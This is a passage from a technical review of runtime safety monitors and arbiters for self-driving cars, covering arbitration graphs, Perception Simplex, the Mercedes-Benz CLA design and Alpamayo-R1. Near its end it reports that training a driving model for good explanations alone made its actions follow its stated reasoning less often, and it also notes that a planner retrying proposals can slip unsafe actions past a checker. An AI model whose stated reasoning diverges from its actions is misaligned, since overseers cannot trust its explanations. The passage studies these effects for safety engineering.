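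The safe distance depends on those numbers, which someone has to choose. If the front car can actually brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres could hit it. Setting b_max to infinity would remove that danger by assuming the front car can stop instantly, but the required gap would then be 65.4 metres and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

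### When two speed estimates disagree

The formula also needs the front car's speed, which two subsystems may estimate differently. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, and the camera subsystem estimates the front car's speed at 20 metres per second while the radar estimates 10. On the radar's estimate, the front car could stop in 6.25 metres instead of 25, so the safe distance is 59.1 metres. The gap therefore passes the check only on the camera's estimate. Averaging the speeds gives a safe distance of 51.3 metres, which is correct only if both subsystems are wrong about the speed.

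A cautious arbiter applies the stricter requirement and starts to brake. If the car brakes immediately at 4 metres per second squared and the camera's estimate was correct, the gap is safe on both estimates after about 0.4 seconds, and the unnecessary braking slows the car by 1.6 metres per second. If the radar's estimate was correct, the car has to brake for about 0.7 seconds before the gap is safe, and it has started in time.

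Braking also gives the arbiter time to check which estimate was wrong. After 0.4 seconds, the gap should be 50.3 metres if the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second and 46.3 metres if at 10. A lidar can easily measure a difference of four metres, and the arbiter can then relax or keep the limit based on the measurement.

Obeying the strictest limit works here because both estimates allow the car to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same principle to several vehicles at once, by working out the highest acceleration each vehicle permits and obeying the lowest of these limits. They point out that this would fail if their rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. One rule could then require acceleration and another braking, and no action would satisfy both. An arbiter has the same problem when one obstacle report requires a swerve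 to the left and another a swerve to the right.

Always taking the stricter estimate would also keep the car slow if a radar often underestimated speeds, adding to the passive behaviour that SafetyNet's layer already caused.

### Arbitration graphs

SafetyNet has one main planner, but a larger system may have many behaviours, such as following a lane, changing lanes and parking, and different teams may write them using different methods. Arbitration graphs, which researchers first developed for robot football, are a method for choosing between behaviours. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) adds verification to them.

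Each behaviour in the graph has a condition that determines when it may start and another that determines when it may continue. At every step, the arbiter does the following:

1. It finds the behaviours whose conditions hold in the current situation.
2. It ranks them, for instance by a fixed priority or by estimated cost.
3. It asks the top-ranked behaviour for a command, which for a car is a trajectory.
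4. It runs the verifier on that command. If the command passes, the car executes it.
5. If the command fails, the arbiter moves to the next behaviour on the list.

If nothing passes, the arbiter reports that it has no safe option. An entry in the list can be another arbiter with its own list, and developers can reserve the slowest checks for the higher levels of the graph.

Developers put their preferences into the ranking and their safety requirements into the verifier. A team can therefore add an experimental behaviour at the top of the list without having to prove that it is safe, because the arbiter will ignore any of its commands that fail verification. As Spieker and colleagues acknowledge, the system is then only as safe as the verifier's assumptions. Because the arbiter stops at the first command that passes, the car also follows the highest-ranked acceptable option, which may not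 be the safest.

### From the last manoeuvre to an emergency stop

For a car, Spieker and colleagues require each behaviour to supply both the trajectory it intends to follow and a fail-safe trajectory as a way out. The verifier checks that the intended trajectory is within the car's physical limits and obeys the traffic rules. It then computes all the space that each nearby vehicle could occupy, under worst-case assumptions about how it will move, and checks that the fail-safe trajectory stays clear of that space.

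The intended trajectory may therefore enter space that another car could conceivably reach, as long as the self-driving car can still escape. This is the Simplex switching rule applied to traffic, since the preferred option may run only while the backup could still keep the car safe. It also addresses the centre-line failure in SafetyNet, where each trajectory passed but nothing tested whether the car would still be able to escape.

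Three fallbacks rank below the ordinary behaviours. The first continues the last planned trajectory, which covers several seconds and so will often still be good if a behaviour produces nothing usable for one step. If that trajectory is no longer suitable, the car follows the fail-safe one. The last fallback is an emergency stop, used when even the fail-safe trajectory's assumptions no longer hold, perhaps because another vehicle did something the worst case didn't include.

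The emergency stop doesn't have to pass the verifier, because a last resort that could fail its own check might leave the car with no command at all. Spieker and colleagues say the stop must be simple and deterministic, and must not depend on knowledge of the surroundings. They promise in their abstract that the car will execute only verified commands, but the emergency stop is an exception, and it applies when the car is most likely to be in trouble.

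The arbitration graphs paper illustrates the order of fallbacks with the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. A bug stops the "eat the closest dot" behaviour from producing a valid command. The arbiter then tries a random move, which the verifier rejects because it leads into a wall. Finally, Pac-Man stays where he is, which needs no verification. This is safe in the example because the ghosts are far away, but it would be the worst choice if a ghost were two squares behind him. A car that stops in a fast lane may be in a similar position.

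*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that fully checks each recovery trajectory before the car starts to follow it, then runs lighter checks while the car carries it out. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes. As in the earlier work, this braking is an exception because it doesn't have the same assurance as a verified trajectory.

In a small driving experiment, Spieker and colleagues used a simulator with realistic scenes built by hand from a test track in Karlsruhe. They deliberately made the starting condition for a left lane change too optimistic, so that the car would try to move in front of a faster vehicle close behind in the next lane. Without verification, the car chose the lane change at 1.9 seconds and the two vehicles collided at 5.3 seconds. With verification, the arbiter found that the fail-safe trajectory overlapped the space the other vehicle might reach, so it rejected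 the lane change and chose the next option, staying in lane. The car slowed and waited until the other vehicle had passed.

The researchers also report that the fallbacks kept the car's commands stable in simulations where behaviours were very likely to produce broken trajectories. These results show that the algorithm works as intended, but they don't support the paper's claim of a significant reduction in accident risk. A handful of chosen scenes gives no accident rate, and the main scene contains a fault that the researchers knew the verifier could detect.

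### Waiting until the last safe moment

An arbiter can sometimes wait before responding to a failed check. If a predicted collision is three seconds away and an emergency stop would take one, the faulty subsystem has two seconds in which it might correct itself. *The Safety Shell* presents an arbiter designed around this spare time.

The design uses two or more complete driving channels, each with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planner. The arbiter tests each channel's trajectory against every channel's picture. For each moment of the trajectory, it multiplies the probability of a harmful event by its severity and compares the result with a threshold. It then calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car could keep following the trajectory and still reach safety through an emergency manoeuvre.

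By default, the arbiter uses the channel its designers prefer, usually the most comfortable one. If that channel's trajectory becomes dangerous, the arbiter switches to another channel with a safe trajectory, though not necessarily at once. It uses the emergency manoeuvre only when no channel offers a safe trajectory and the time to escape has nearly run out (0.4 seconds left in the tests).

In one simulated example, a pedestrian is about to cross the road. The first channel places the pedestrian well away from the road, and the second places the pedestrian at its edge. The first channel's trajectory leads to a collision when tested against the second channel's estimate of the pedestrian's position, and the last safe moment to intervene is 1.6 seconds away. The second channel is set to take over only when 1.5 seconds or less remain, so the arbiter leaves the first channel in control. A tenth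 of a second later, 1.5 seconds remain and the first channel still hasn't corrected its error, so the arbiter switches to the second channel, which slows the vehicle smoothly.

These settings come from a calculation about comfort. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs 57 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 8 needs 25. The car covers the 32-metre difference in 1.6 seconds, so a channel meant to brake gently must take over at least 1.6 seconds before the last moment for emergency braking. A channel that the designers trust less, perhaps because it often reports obstacles that aren't there, can have a shorter setting, which gives it more time to withdraw a false alarm before the car brakes.

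Unlike Uber's action suppression, which always lasted one second, this delay depends on how much time the car has left to escape.

The researchers simulated ten kinds of fault at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h and compared the Safety Shell with several other designs. When only the first channel had a fault, such as a missed pedestrian or a wrongly predicted merge, a car with no second channel crashed in most runs, while the Safety Shell never crashed and always completed its journey. A full driving channel can also steer around an obstacle, real or not, where a simple fallback can only stop. When the second channel reported a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, the Safety Shell's hardest braking averaged 0.2 metres per second squared, compared with 8 for two designs that responded with fixed emergency braking.

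In another test, one of two channels failed to detect a pedestrian in the lane, and the other failed to detect a vehicle alongside. The arbiter tested the trajectories against what both channels had detected. The car braked, let the vehicle go by, and then drove around the pedestrian.

Like voting, the method failed when channels shared an error. The two-channel version crashed every time the first two channels both missed the same object or both put it in the wrong place. Adding a third channel without the fault prevented all of these crashes. However, the simulation gave the third channel a correct picture, and the researchers say that nobody yet has a way to measure how different two channels are.

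Some of the design's other limits could matter more in real traffic. The researchers set the risk threshold by their own judgement of what was unreasonable. On a crowded street, the channels might reject one another's trajectories until the car could not move. And if every option is dangerous, including the emergency manoeuvre, the arbiter doesn't search for the least harmful one.

### Safe commands that ruin the journey

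An override can prevent collisions but leave the car unable to finish its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe at every moment, and so pass a collision test, but make the mission impossible, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a forbidden area or using too much fuel.

The monitor predicts the next few steps that would follow from a command. At each step, it checks whether the car would still be safe and able to complete the rest of the mission within its fuel budget. If either check fails, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

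Each method ran 108 times in a simple driving simulator, with faults deliberately planted in the high-level commands. Without any monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. With monitors that checked only driving safety, it completed 40% to 48%, and chance could explain the difference. Those monitors detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised the completion rate to 73%. In a trial of 36 runs per method, with a learned planner giving the commands, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

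When the monitor checked only one step ahead, it intervened about 17 times per run, and the system still completed only 52% of missions because the monitor detected problems too late to fix them. When it checked four steps ahead, it intervened about five times per run and the system completed 72%.

The fallback was the weak part. In all 30 failed missions, it had already taken over and failed to recover, and 24 of the 30 included a breach of the driving-safety limits. The monitor tests the planner's command but not the fallback's, so it can replace one failing command with another. The emergency stop in the arbitration graph is likewise exempt from the check that triggers it. Tsai and Hariri suggest a stronger recovery controller and a planner that can work out a new route.

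### Choosing among fallback controllers

A system can also have several verified fallbacks and pick the one that suits the situation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a small delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. The robot has two controllers. One returns it to the path sooner but has to start closer to the path, while the slower one can recover the robot from a wider range of positions and angles.

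For each controller and each range of bends in the path, a program calculates in advance the region of positions and angles from which the controller provably brings the robot back without crossing the one-metre limit. This takes a laptop about 100 minutes per controller. On the robot, the arbiter only looks up the regions that apply to the bends ahead, which takes 0.028 milliseconds on average. The unverified controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could still recover from the robot's predicted next position. Once a fallback is running, the arbiter can switch to a faster one as soon as the robot enters that controller's region.

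In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the robot stayed within a metre of the path in every run, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds each time. With two fallbacks, the main controller drifted 44 centimetres on average before the arbiter intervened, compared with 39 or 41 with a single fallback.

The real robot didn't move exactly as the equations predicted, because they left out wheel slip and the time its motors take to respond. When the arbiter checked only one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11 metres from the path. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds and either fallback alone, it stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions. When the arbiter could switch between the two fallbacks, the robot crossed the limit three times in 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds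 kept it within the limit in every arrangement, and the researchers found that figure by trial rather than proof. They then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The network needed about one intervention per lap and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of the path, though they made only three runs.

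## A simple obstacle detector that checks a learned one: Perception Simplex

SafetyNet and the arbitration graphs test a trajectory only against the obstacles that perception reports, so a trajectory that would hit a lorry perception missed can pass every test. The original Simplex architecture has the same weakness.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, addressed this gap by running a second, simpler obstacle detector beside the learned one. The team included Lui Sha, who had introduced Simplex. They began by looking at fatal crashes of cars under automated control, four of which had public investigation reports. In three, the car had not detected a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, at Tempe, changing labels had led the software to ignore a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed their system to catch misses and left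 other perception errors for later. (An earlier version of the paper calls the design Synergistic Redundancy.)

### What the simple detector has to report

The learned detector supplies everything the planner needs, including labels. The simple detector only has to report how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, because that is enough to avoid a collision. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, so label changes like those in Tempe would not affect it. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, such as traffic on the far side of a dividing wall, because the car would have to hit the wall first. There must be a strict limit on how much it overestimates an obstacle's distance, since overestimating is dangerous, while underestimating only makes the drive less smooth.

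The arbiter goes through the simple detector's obstacles and checks whether the learned detector has reported each one.

| Simple detector | Learned detector | Arbiter's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an object the car could hit | Reports nothing | Emergency braking |
| Reports an object that poses no collision risk | Reports nothing | Informs the learned side, no override |
| Reports nothing | Reports an object | No override, and the planner handles the object as usual |
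| Reports an object | Reports the same object | No override |

An object poses a collision risk if it and the car could occupy the same space within the time the car needs to stop. The arbiter never removes an object from the learned detector's list, so adding the simple detector cannot hide anything the learned one has found. The drawback is extra false alarms, as with two voting channels that can each trigger the brakes.

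Suppose a deer jumps in front of the car and only the simple detector reports it. The arbiter brakes. If the learned detector then reports the deer too, the last row of the table applies and the arbiter releases its override, even if the planner goes on to hit the deer. Bansal and colleagues point out that hitting the deer may be the planner's way of avoiding a worse collision with another vehicle. The simple side has no route planning, so it can't determine whether this is the case. The design therefore still needs a separate trajectory check.

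### The detection guarantee

The simple detector is an existing lidar program called Depth Clustering, which uses geometry and no machine learning. The lidar's lasers are stacked vertically, so it measures a column of points in each direction. The program starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a lorry. When the slope changes by more than 10°, the program marks the point as part of an obstacle.

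*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, proves when this method must succeed. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle, and let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle. The slope changes from 0° to α, then from α to 90°. These two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, which is above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, α itself must exceed 10° for the method to detect it.

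An obstacle therefore has to be tall enough for the beams to hit it, and the beams spread out with distance. Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line that stays above the required height at every distance. For the lidar in their simulator, the program always detects an obstacle if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

where y is its height and x its distance, both in metres. An obstacle 0.75 metres tall, about the height of the back of a saloon car, is certain to show up within 21 metres. For a 30-centimetre crate the distance is 9 metres. At 40 metres, the distance in this report's opening example, the guarantee covers only objects at least 1.45 metres tall. The program may well detect shorter ones, but nobody can count on it.

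The guarantee also requires the obstacle to be wide enough to fill the sideways gap between beams, which is about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar on Waymo's cars. The obstacle's surface must rise more steeply than 10°. At least one beam must hit the road in front of it, so it must be more than 6.7 metres from a Waymo car, though extra lidars mounted lower down can cover the nearer space. The basic proof assumes flat ground and an obstacle that stands on it. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to slopes, to obstacles with a gap underneath, and to small errors in the measured distance, and each extension changes the required height.

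The hardest condition to meet is that every beam must return from the first solid surface it reaches. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, and so can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering's later steps remove false alarms, and in principle they could remove a real obstacle too.

### From detection range to speed limit

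The guarantee is useful when the car drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Bansal and colleagues assumed braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and a 10-centimetre margin. Under these assumptions, the car must stay below 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h) to stop within 21.1 metres. If it also has to stop for 30-centimetre crates, the limit falls to about 11.5 metres per second (41 km/h). A lidar with more beams would raise both limits.

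Bad weather shortens the lidar's range, so the speed limit has to fall too. The team's rule of thumb cuts the speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. In the earlier version of the paper, if slowing down is not enough, the simple side commands the car to find a safe place to stop.

The 0.01-second delay is optimistic. In the team's measurements, the simple detector took 7.3 milliseconds on average but 38.4 at worst, and the comparison with the learned detector added up to 9.8 more. Using both worst-case times lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. The simple detector was still much faster than the learned perception software, which averaged about 70 milliseconds.

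### The 2022 experiments

Bansal and colleagues first ran the simple detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, of which 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the proof to apply. A program confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in the other 10, all of the same vehicle, the detector had split the vehicle into two objects.

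Finding no misses in 7,565 cases supports the proof, but it isn't strong evidence that the miss rate is very low. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could still be about 1 in 2,500. They weren't independent, because many were the same objects in successive frames. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

Bansal and colleagues tested the whole design in the LGSVL simulator, with Baidu's Apollo software as the learned side. The car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane from 80 combinations of speed and distance, ten times each. The researchers made the system treat the vehicle as one that Apollo had missed, and compared the results with an ideal case in which the car braked from the first instant. Below 17.7 metres per second, the worst outcomes in the two cases were the same, so the car crashed only where ideal braking would have failed too. Above that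 speed, it sometimes stopped in time, partly because false alarms had made it brake early. The simulation shows that the braking works once a miss has occurred, but not how often learned detectors miss obstacles, because the researchers created every miss.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection limit from cars to air taxis, which need to detect obstacles below them as they descend. It calculates the greatest distance at which the lidar is certain to detect the smallest obstacle that matters.

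### Synergistic Simplex: letting the two sides talk

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, and its only response to a dangerous miss is to stop. It may therefore stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex*, which several of the same researchers published in May 2026, is meant to reduce these needless stops by passing information both ways between the learned and verified sides.

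When a proposed action fails the safety check, the arbiter sends the planner the constraint that the action broke, such as the location of the missed obstacle, and asks for a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. The proof of safety is that the car always takes either an action that has passed the check or the verified braking action. This assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that braking is always still available. The proof also treats the exchange as instantaneous, although a car moving at 17.7 metres per second would travel 1.8 metres if the planner took 0.1 seconds to reply.

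The other link carries lane positions from the learned side to the simple detector. The arbiter still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified machine learning, so this second link needs a justification. The paper models the driving software as a graph whose arrows show where a fault can spread. If the verified side used an output that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, one fault could disable both, and the paper proves that this would break the original guarantee. The verified side may use lane detection because neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector feeds the other. The car is as safe as it was under Perception Simplex if obstacle detection fails while lane detection is correct. If lane detection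 fails, the paper argues, the car was already in danger of leaving its lane, and the older design gave no guarantee for that case either, which the paper compares to brake failure.

The newer design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault in either function has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action, and that a lane detection fault has a 50% chance of misleading the simple detector. If both functions fail, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of an unsafe action with no verified side, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

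How much this matters depends on how often the two fail together, and the graph test doesn't measure that. The test counts two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even if a third feeds both. In the experiments, one trained network produced both the lane positions and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a gap in the training data could affect both. The network might miss a stopped vehicle and misplace the lane boundary so that the vehicle seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake for that vehicle, while Synergistic Simplex would only ease off the throttle.

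The proof also assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary. It still holds for obstacles moving away, because they leave the car more room, but not for anything crossing the road, such as the woman in Tempe.

### The 2026 experiments

The researchers tested the lane link in CARLA, the simulator Gilpin had used, with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. They recorded its actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if it had not detected the obstacle. There was no other traffic, and the weather was clear. Each of three systems drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past an obstacle in the next lane that was close to the car's lane.

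| System | Crashes, obstacle in own lane | Crashes, obstacle in next lane | Runs finished, obstacle in next lane | Average time of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane link clearly reduced needless stops in this scene, and the few that remained happened when the lane estimate placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. But the experiment ended each run when the car came to a full stop, so a single unnecessary stop counted as a failed journey, even though a real car could have set off again. Neither of the protected systems finished a run with an obstacle in the car's own lane, again because stopping ended the run.

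TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from outside, so the researchers tested the other link separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car got past the missed obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs (74%). The paper compares this with the CARLA runs, none of which finished, but those used a different planner and simulator. Without nuPlan runs with the link switched off, we can't tell how much the link contributed. No one has tested both links together in one car.

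*Synergistic Simplex* reports no computing times. Its CARLA tests used a lidar that scanned only once every half second, and a delay that long would lower the 2022 speed limit from 17.7 to about 14.4 metres per second.

### Can a new planner inherit the old safety argument?

Much of the appeal of these designs is that the safety argument depends on the checker and the fallback, not the learned planner, so in principle a developer can retrain or replace the planner every month without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true. The paper is a draft (version 0.5, September 2026) with proofs but no experiments, so others need to check its results.

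In their first example of how the promise can fail, a checker tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. A planner that makes a single proposal is replaced by one that keeps submitting different proposals until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. The checker hasn't changed, and the new planner doesn't target its errors, but the 5% figure no longer describes the overall risk. The increase depends on how the errors are related, since retrying would add no risk if the checker made the same error on every proposal. Synergistic Simplex also lets the planner try again, and avoids the problem only by assuming its check never accepts an unsafe action.

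The proposed repair is to certify a whole set of actions before looking at the planner's proposal. The arbiter first works out every state of the world that its observations leave open, for instance every position and speed the vehicle ahead might have. It then permits only actions that are safe in all of those states. If the planner proposes something outside the set, the fallback takes over. Wan and colleagues prove that a limit on the risk of accepting an unsafe proposal holds for every possible planner exactly when the same limit applies to the chance that the set contains any unsafe action at all. Over a whole drive, the chance of breaking the safety specification is then at most

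Γ + Σεₜ + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, εₜ is the chance that the arbiter miscalculates the set at step t, and η is the chance that the engineers' proof about the fallback and the permitted actions doesn't hold. If the arbiter calculates the set by a fixed, correct procedure, εₜ is zero, and the only risk left at runtime lies in the estimate of the state.

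Under partial observation, the reliability of that estimate may depend on the planner. Suppose engineers measure how often the true state falls within the estimated range while a cautious planner drives. A bolder planner may take the car into situations where the estimate is worse, and the measured figure would then no longer apply. The range must be valid however the car drives, and for all the variables at once. If 13 independent variables each have a 95% range, the chance that all of them are within range is about 51%.

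Some ambiguity can't be removed by a better arbiter. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest chance that the arbiter permits something unsafe in the dangerous state, and β is the highest chance that it refuses the safe action in the safe state. δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they can always be told apart.

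Suppose fog hides everything more than 15 metres ahead. An empty road and a road with a stopped car 20 metres away give the same readings, so δ is 0. Continuing at 20 metres per second is safe only on the empty road. An arbiter that permits this on the blocked road at most 1% of the time must refuse it on the empty road at least 99% of the time. If the readings differed partly between the two roads, with δ at 0.5, the arbiter would still have to refuse on the empty road at least 49% of the time. Taking more readings doesn't help while they remain the same for both roads.

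The car can be safe without resolving the ambiguity. Engineers may be able to show in advance that the dangerous state can't occur, the car can choose an action that is safe in both states, or it can hand over to the fallback. The speed limit in Perception Simplex is an example of the second option, because below that speed the car can stop for any stationary obstacle that meets the guarantee's conditions, including one it hasn't detected yet.

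Wan and colleagues add that the planner must not be able to bypass the checker. Their proof covers a single checkpoint between the planner and the controls, so a car with separate checkpoints for functions such as steering and braking would need a new proof. Information from the planner is harmless if it can only shrink the set of permitted actions. A rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would break the guarantee.

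The lane link in Synergistic Simplex shrinks the set and also affects when the car has to stop. If a lane estimate places an obstacle in the next lane, the car may keep moving where it would otherwise have had to stop. A developer who replaces only the planner can keep the safety argument, but one who replaces the lane detector must show again that its lane estimates are correct. In TransFuser++, the planner and lane detector are part of the same network, so retraining the planner may change the lane estimates.

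## Two driving systems in one production car: the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Carmakers are preparing to sell cars that rely on large single networks like TransFuser++. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, presented a design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned driving system runs alongside a conventional one and an arbiter chooses between them.

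The learned system is end-to-end, while the conventional one, which NVIDIA calls classical, has separate components for detection, prediction and planning. Huang said that the learned system is very skilled, but that nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever. NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building the classical system so engineers could trace its decisions.

### What the evaluator decides

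According to Rev's transcript *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Huang said that both systems run at once and that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which one drives. The learned system drives if the evaluator is confident that it can handle the situation safely. Otherwise control goes to the classical system, which Huang called simpler and safer.

This resembles Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback, with the evaluator as guardian. But Huang gave no threshold for switching and didn't explain what the evaluator compares. Several designs are possible, and each has a weakness.

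The evaluator might use the learned system's own confidence, but it would then miss any error that the system makes confidently.

The evaluator might instead test the learned trajectory against the classical system's list of objects. That would reveal a pedestrian whom only the learned system had missed. But if the list was wrong, the evaluator could reject a good trajectory and hand control to the classical system, which would be working from the same wrong list.

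Or it might compare the two trajectories with each other, but many differences would be harmless. Suppose the learned system plans to pass a cyclist at 10 metres per second, and the classical system plans to stay behind at 5. After four seconds the planned positions are 20 metres apart, yet both plans may be safe.

NVIDIA's written announcement, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, describes an end-to-end system for the core driving and a parallel classical system, built on NVIDIA's Halos safety software, that adds redundancy and guardrails. It doesn't mention the evaluator. A description of Halos on SelfDrivingCars360 adds that the guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, including perception and automatic emergency braking. So the classical system can probably detect obstacles itself, but neither account explains how its findings affect the choice of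 system.

The switching rule also gives the classical system a difficult job. Huang's main argument for a learned system that reasons is that it can break a rare situation down into familiar ones. But its confidence is also most likely to be low in rare situations, and the evaluator would then switch to software that depends on engineers having anticipated the situation. The classical system could just slow down, but the earlier cases showed that this isn't always safe.

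The driver is a further fallback, and must supervise the CLA's system constantly because it is Level 2. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* requires a Level 2 system to detect failures and return control to the driver, whereas a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely by itself. The Tempe crash showed that an inattentive person can be a very weak safeguard. But an attentive driver may correct the car before a bad decision by the evaluator has any effect, so a good accident record would not measure the evaluator alone.

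### The car and the research model

Huang called the learned system Alpamayo, but that is also the name of a family of research models. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Alpamayo 1 as a 10-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released for researchers. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intended Alpamayo as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars. The written announcement of the CLA's software doesn't name Alpamayo.

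NVIDIA's two accounts also differ on the launch date. Huang said the car would be on US roads in the first quarter of 2026, while in the announcement NVIDIA expected the driving software to be there by the end of the year.

The main technical source on the research model is NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The paper's models used two front cameras, and NVIDIA measured their speed on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell processor, while Huang said the CLA has two of NVIDIA's Orin chips. The results show how one might check a model of this type, but they are not measurements of the car.

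### What an end-to-end system leaves to check

In a modular system, an arbiter can compare the planner's trajectory with the object list that the planner received. An end-to-end network may have no such list. It passes information between its layers as embeddings, which are long rows of numbers with no specified meaning. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's self-driving research, says in Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* that systems developed this way "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't verify each part and then combine the results.

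The arbiter can still run tests like SafetyNet's on the final trajectory. The collision test needs a list of obstacles, which a separate detector like the one in Perception Simplex could supply.

Alternatively, developers can train the network to output an object list as well as a trajectory. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that does this. The model's components exchange embeddings, but it also outputs descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form other software can read. Waymo says this allows it to validate the model's output while the car is driving.

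An object list from the same network is weaker evidence than one from a separate detector, because if the network misses a pedestrian, the list and the trajectory will probably agree. The trajectory can also depend on embeddings that the list leaves out. The car might slow down for a pedestrian who isn't on the list, and an arbiter that relied on the list would have no information to justify slowing down.

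When a model explains its decisions in words, a monitor can also compare its stated reasoning with its trajectory, as the one in *Drive the Thoughts* does. Alpamayo-R1 shows the effect of training a model to pass such a check.

### Training a model to do what it says

Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead has stopped. It then produces a trajectory for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA first trained it to imitate examples from 700,000 video segments. Each example links a driving decision from a fixed list to causes visible before the decision.

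NVIDIA then trained the model with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produced several explanations, each paired with a trajectory. A scoring program rewarded each pair, and training made the higher-scoring pairs more likely. To score agreement, the program translated the trajectory into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracted the intended behaviour from the explanation, and compared the two using fixed rules. A pair scored 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either didn't or if the program could not interpret the explanation.

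The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters. The grade for reasoning runs from 0 to 5.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters | Average distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% | 2.12 m |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% | 1.92 m |
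| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% | 1.94 m |

With a reward for reasoning alone, the model wrote better explanations but followed them less often. A good explanation is therefore poor evidence about what the car will do. (The grade itself isn't available on the road, because another AI model assigns it by comparing the explanation with a reference answer.)

Rewarding agreement raised it from 0.53 to 0.85 and brought the trajectories closer to the human driver's, but close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%. The paper gives no margin of error, so this rise may be chance. Still, the large gain in agreement did not visibly improve safety by this measure. Close encounters fell to 3.7% only when NVIDIA also rewarded safety directly, and agreement then fell slightly.

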